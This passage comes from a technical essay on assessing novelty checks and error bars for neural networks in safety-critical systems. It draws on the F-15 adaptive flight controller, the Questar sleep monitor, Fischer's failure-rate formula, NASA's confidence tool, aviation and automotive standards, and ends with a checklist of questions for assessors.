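The engineers then added a floating limiter, which puts a window around the network's command. The command can move quickly inside the window, but the window itself moves slowly. If the command reaches the edge, the limiter holds it there, stops the network's learning and starts a timer. If the command is still at the edge after 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the conventional control laws take over. With this limiter, the peak acceleration in the same tests was about 2.3 g.

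A novelty alarm must likewise leave enough time to compute the score, confirm the alarm, switch to the fallback and overcome the system's momentum. Restricting the network's output during confirmation makes the delay less dangerous.

The time available can change during a manoeuvre. Larson and colleagues therefore repeated each simulation, inserting the faulty command half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. They generally flew only conditions in which the simulated loads stayed within 80 per cent of the aircraft's design limit. An engineer can test a novelty check in the same way by inserting a sensor fault at many different moments.

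### Repeated alarms

If an input hovers near the threshold, the system may switch back and forth between the network and the fallback, which can itself be dangerous. A lower threshold for returning to the network prevents this. In the tanh example, the system could switch to the fallback when the weight variance exceeds 0.010 (at x = 1.39) and return only when it falls below 0.009 (at x = 1.14). The engineer can also require the score to stay low for some time, or require a person to reset the system. On the F-15 project, the control-room display kept an exceeded limit in red until the pilot cycled a switch.

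*Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* describes a separate novelty detector, built with a one-class boundary, for the F-15 controller. The detector distinguishes harmless transients from failures by how long the novelty lasts and how large it is. A system could similarly respond at once to an extreme score but wait for several mild ones before responding.

The novelty score can indicate severity only if it keeps rising as inputs become more unusual. If the error bar levels off, as in the tanh example, a separate check has to measure severity, such as the input's distance from the training data or the density of training data around it.

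In a few simulations with large failures, the floating limiter reacted too readily and disconnected the network almost as soon as the network came on. Scripted control inputs partly caused this, and the engineers solved the problem by replaying the inputs of a human pilot, who could compensate for the reduced stability. A false-alarm rate can therefore be misleading if it is measured with unrealistic operator behaviour.

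### What to log

The log should contain the raw and cleaned inputs, the score, the network's output, the decision, and the versions of the network and threshold. The F-15's research computer stored the network's signals whenever the network was on. It also kept a list of mode changes, which Larson and colleagues found particularly useful for tracing faults after a flight.

Logging accepted inputs also matters, because their novelty scores may rise gradually before any alarm sounds. Most networks are built on the assumption that the process producing the data does not change over time, and rising novelty can show that it has. Nabney and colleagues recommend monitoring novelty partly for this reason. If the antenna monitor, which is set for about 216 false alarms a day, began to raise 300 alarms every day, conditions would probably have changed.

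Somebody should diagnose each logged input before adding it to the training data, because training on a single faulty record can stop the novelty check from flagging that fault.

### When there is no safe fallback

A novelty check can make a system more dangerous if the fallback is unreliable. Suppose that 100 of every million inputs are novel, and that the network would make a dangerous mistake on half of them. A check that catches 90 per cent of novel inputs prevents about 45 of these mistakes. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the system also uses the fallback on about 10,000 normal inputs that the network would have handled correctly. If the fallback fails dangerously once in 1,000 uses, it causes about 10 failures and the check is worth having. If it fails once in 100 uses, it causes about 100, and the system would be safer without the check.

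The F-15 network is a harder case because it is meant to help after something unexpected has happened. A badly damaged aircraft may be uncontrollable under the conventional control laws, so disconnecting the network because the situation is novel could remove it when the pilot most needs it.

Adding a second adaptive controller does not easily solve this. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, explains that aviation guidance prefers redundant systems that calculate the same answer in different ways. But two adaptive controllers may reach the same final state by different routes, so a disagreement between them along the way does not show that either has failed.

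If a system has no safe fallback, an engineer can limit how far and how fast the network's output may change. The system may also be able to act before the input becomes novel, for example by slowing a vehicle when the novelty score starts to rise. Some systems can keep a larger safety margin at all times, so a bad output does less harm. If none of these measures reduces the risk enough, the network is unsuitable for the task, even with a better alarm.

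### Two assessments by Aston University and Lloyd's Register

In 1997, Nabney and colleagues reported how assessors had examined two neural-network projects, checking both how the developers had worked and whether the product met its specification. They compared the software that runs a network to a compiler, and the trained weights to machine code. Conventional methods can assess the software, but the weights mean little to a human reader, so assessors have to evaluate the trained network statistically. Similarly, an assessor can inspect the code that computes a novelty score, but needs test data to judge whether the score detects novel inputs.

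Questar, a medical product developed by Oxford University with Oxford Instruments, used recordings of brain activity to track a person's wakefulness second by second. Analysing a night's sleep by hand took about an hour and gave one result every 30 seconds, while Questar analysed the whole night in ten seconds. Its neural network sorted the recordings into three classes, and the software converted the result into a wakefulness score between −1 and 1.

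The assessors praised the testing, which included 7,200 samples and diagnostic trials under clinical conditions. The developers had also constructed error bars, but these did not generalise well to new data. The network tended to classify novel data as wakefulness. The developers knew about this, but the product in clinical use had no monitor for novel inputs. It could therefore have classified the signal from a loose electrode as a sign that the patient was awake.

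The assessment report does not explain why the error bars failed. Questar used radial basis function networks. If their units were Gaussian, the error bars may have become narrower away from the training data, as they do in the relevance vector machine, which could explain the failure.

The assessors also questioned whether the data were representative. Nobody had studied how different types of recorder affected the readings, so every patient's readings might have been novel inputs at a hospital that used a different recorder. The developers also had not asked clinicians how serious each kind of misclassification would be. Without that information, an engineer cannot choose a sensible balance between false alarms and missed novel inputs.

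The other project, then still at an early stage, was the engine-control work at Aston that led to Lowe and Zapart's comparison. The assessors found that the team had explored suitable error bars particularly thoroughly. But the team had assumed the same Gaussian noise everywhere without testing that assumption or checking how much the network depended on it. This is a serious gap if the error bars are used to check for novelty, because assuming constant noise can make them much too narrow around an isolated measurement.

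The engine project also had not ranked its objectives by priority, and its early findings were scattered through notebooks. Neither project's specification set numerical performance targets at the start. Questar's developers agreed that earlier targets would have helped. For a novelty check, the specification should state the required detection rate, false-alarm rate and response time before anyone sees the test results.

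Nabney and colleagues concluded that safety-critical applications should monitor the novelty of their inputs. Their two cases support this advice but do not test it, since neither system was running such a monitor.

### Fischer's failure-rate calculation

Nicolas Fischer (1997) continued the project with Lloyd's Register in a master's thesis at Aston, also called *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*. He wanted to include neural networks in a safety case, a documented argument that an installation is and will remain acceptably safe. The argument includes a numerical failure rate. Under the draft standard he used, a function at the strictest safety integrity level, level 4, may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands.

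Fischer considered a network that monitors equipment. It fails if its whole error bar lies in the normal range while the true value is in the dangerous range. If values above a limit L are dangerous, his calculation takes the form

failure rate = ∫ P(t > L | x) p(x) dx

For each input x, the network's prediction and error bar give the probability that the true value t is above the limit. The calculation multiplies this probability by the data density p(x), so that common inputs count more than rare ones, and integrates over all inputs. Fischer proposed modelling p(x) with a mixture of Gaussians and estimating the integral by Monte Carlo, which averages values at many random points.

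He concluded that the result covers all the hazards he had identified, including novel inputs, because the error bars account for novelty. He considered it better founded than the failure estimates for traditional software. But he had not tried the calculation on an industrial example and listed that as future work.

The formula has a serious weakness. Novel inputs are those for which p(x) is very low, so they contribute almost nothing to the total, however badly the network performs on them.

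The tanh example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the true relation is t = x and values above 2 are dangerous. At x = 10 the true value is 10, but the network outputs 1.30 with an error bar of 0.148. The limit is 4.7 error bars above the output, so the formula gives a probability of about one in a million that the true value is dangerous.

The density makes the problem worse, because the Gaussian fitted to the three training inputs gives inputs above 9.5 a total probability of about 10⁻³¹. The calculation therefore estimates that these inputs contribute about 10⁻³⁷ to the failure rate. If a sensor fault produces a reading of 10 once in every 10,000 demands, the true contribution is 10⁻⁴, the whole allowance for level 4.

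Perfect error bars would not fix this. They would raise the probability of danger at x = 10 from 10⁻⁶ to 1, but the contribution from that input would still be only 10⁻³¹. The density model describes how often inputs occurred during data collection, not how often sensors break or operators use the system in new conditions.

The Monte Carlo method also has a sampling problem. Fischer describes drawing points uniformly from the input space, but with a dozen sensors, hardly any would fall among the data. Drawing points from the density model is more efficient, though almost none would be novel.

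The calculation can still be useful for familiar inputs if the error bars are accurate there. The engineer then has to add a separate term for each foreseeable novel condition:

rate of the condition × chance that the check misses it × chance that the miss is dangerous

The fault rate has to come from maintenance records, sensor reliability figures or expert judgement, and the chance that the check misses the fault has to come from tests. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 demands and the check caught it in all ten independent trials. The miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. If every miss is dangerous, this fault could contribute up to 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per demand. The total also needs a term for failures of the fallback. The calculation excludes conditions that nobody has foreseen, and this should be noted in the safety case.

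### NASA's confidence tool

NASA also developed error bars for the F-15's network. In the original design, a conventional controller calculated how to move the control surfaces to produce the response the pilot wanted. If damage made the aircraft respond differently, the network learned to add a correction. Gupta and Schumann's *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* describes software that calculated an error bar for that correction while the network was learning. The software used a Bayesian method based on the network's weights and the history of its training data.

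The tool was tested in three aircraft simulations. In the first, the aircraft was healthy. The network made only small corrections, and its error bars widened briefly after a pilot command and then narrowed. In the other two, a control surface stuck 1.5 seconds into the run, at a different angle in each. The corrections and the error bars both became much larger. In the more severe case, the aircraft was close to losing stability, the network's output oscillated strongly, and the error bars were very wide.

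Gupta, Guenther and colleagues report a longer test on NASA's F-15 simulator, at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75, with a failure affecting a canard, one of the small control surfaces in front of the wings. The error bar was narrow before the failure and widened substantially after it. It was much narrower again during later pilot commands, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the network was adapting to the failure.

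These simulations are encouraging because the failure changed how the aircraft responded to its controls, and a check on the inputs alone can miss such a change. But the graphs show only the total width of the error bars, not how much of the widening came from unfamiliar inputs and how much from the network's poor fit to the new situation. The simulations also cover only a few selected failures, so they can't be used to estimate a detection rate or false-alarm rate.

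The later narrowing is weaker evidence, because the error bars of a model with the wrong form also narrow as data accumulate. In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. The tool cannot detect when learning has settled on weights that are better than any nearby set but much worse than the best one.

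It therefore helps to compare the error bar with the aircraft's actual control errors. *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (Jacklin, 2006) does this for a 2-degree failure of the left tail surface, and reports high confidence alongside small control errors. This is better evidence that the network had adapted than the error bar alone, though it covers only one case.

Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues suggested using the tool's output to start and stop the network's learning. They also thought a modified version could provide a guaranteed limit on the network's error for certification. The second use would need much stronger evidence than the published simulations, because an error bar calculated from a model cannot guarantee that the model is correct.

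The tool's output must also reach someone who can act on it. In *Performance Monitoring and Assessment of Neuro-Adaptive Controllers for Aerospace Applications*, Gupta, Guenther and colleagues planned to pass information on the aircraft's handling to a flight planner, which on the F-15 was the pilot. A pilot dealing with a jammed control surface has little time to interpret a widening band on a graph, so the display would need to recommend an action.

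*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* reports that the network learned in real time during flights in 2006, while the flight control system imposed failures on the aircraft. It is less clear whether the confidence tool flew with it. Jacklin's slides from October 2006 state that NASA tested the tool on the F-15 project, but do not specify whether this was in flight or in a simulator. The monitors that Larson and colleagues built to disconnect the network did not use error bars. The public evidence therefore shows that the tool worked in simulations, but not that anyone relied on it in flight.

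### Current guidance

When Jacklin reviewed the rules in 2008, the US Federal Aviation Administration had not certified any flight controller that learned in operation. Its software guidance, DO-178B, had no special provisions for adaptive systems. Jacklin found that developers would find it especially hard to define performance requirements, verification plans and test cases. He suggested that monitors such as the confidence tool could help, alongside simulation and other evidence.

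He also noted that certification authorities often want failure rates below one in a billion. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. An error bar does not remove the need for that evidence, because its own reliability would have to be shown to a similar standard.

More recent guidance deals with machine learning directly. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define the system's operating conditions and monitor whether its inputs stay within them. The monitoring should cover both the range of each input and the distribution of the inputs, and the system should notify users when inputs fall outside the defined conditions. A separate objective is to give users an indication of how reliable an output is. EASA began consulting on more formal rules in November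 2025.

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system cannot cope with the conditions. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for artificial intelligence, including measures to take during operation. Both require the developer to build a safety argument from several kinds of evidence and to continue monitoring for problems after release.

The main general standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, which grew out of the draft that Fischer used. Its 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses how to use artificial intelligence in safety functions, for instance under the supervision of conventional software. As a technical report, it sets no binding requirements. Work on a fuller specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, followed.

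Error bars alone do not count as evidence of safety under any of these documents. An error bar could contribute to the monitoring that EASA asks for, but the developer would have to show that it widens when the system leaves its intended operating conditions. Designers usually describe those conditions by altitude, speed or rainfall, for example, while an error bar depends on the network's weights. It may stay narrow in snow if the network has learned features that snow does not affect, and it may widen on a rare but permitted road sign. Direct limits on measurable conditions, like those on the F-15, are easier to relate to the specification, and the error bar can help detect unusual inputs within those limits.

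Several of these texts are still changing, so at the start of a project a developer should agree with the certifying body on which editions apply.

### Questions for the developer

An assessor can use the following questions to find out whether a novelty check has any of the faults described so far.

1. **Does the alarm use the weight variance or the total error bar?** Noise can hide a large rise in the weight variance from an alarm on the total.
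2. **How does the score behave far from the data and in the gaps between clusters?** The tanh model's error bar levels off, the Gaussian bump's shrinks, and the straight line's is narrowest at half load, where the engine has no records.
3. **Did the tests use the same approximations as the deployed check?** Ignoring the correlations between weights made half load look like the engine's most familiar condition.
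4. **Who chose the prior variance, and on what grounds?** Good results on familiar inputs do not justify the choice, because they hardly depend on it.
5. **If the network is a classifier, does the check use its raw outputs?** Averaged confidence can stay close to certainty while the variance of the raw output keeps growing.
6. **Which changes in the input can the check not detect?** A network that used only the difference between two pressures gave no warning when both were too high.
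7. **Has anyone examined the isolated records in the training data?** One record from a faulty sensor can make the same fault look familiar when it happens again.
8. **How many independent faults did the tests include, and how many did the check catch at its actual threshold?** Hundreds of readings from one fault are worth little more than a single trial.
9. **How many false alarms will the operator see for each true one?** When novel inputs are rare, even a check with a high detection rate can bury its true alarms in false ones.
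10. **What happens between the first novel input and the fallback taking control?** The F-15's original monitor acted at 6 g, but the acceleration still reached 10.5 g.
11. **How often does the fallback itself fail, and does it depend on the same sensors?** A fallback that failed once in 100 uses caused more failures than the check prevented.
12. **Where does the claimed failure rate account for inputs outside the density model?** Fischer's formula gives them almost no weight, even when the network is certain to be wrong.
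13. **What would make the developer repeat the tests?** Questar's assessors did not know how a different recorder would affect its readings. A new sensor, a retrained network or a change in the cleaning software can all make an old threshold invalid.
14. **What protects the system when the network is wrong on a familiar input?** These mistakes can far outnumber the errors on novel inputs, and a novelty check does not remove them.
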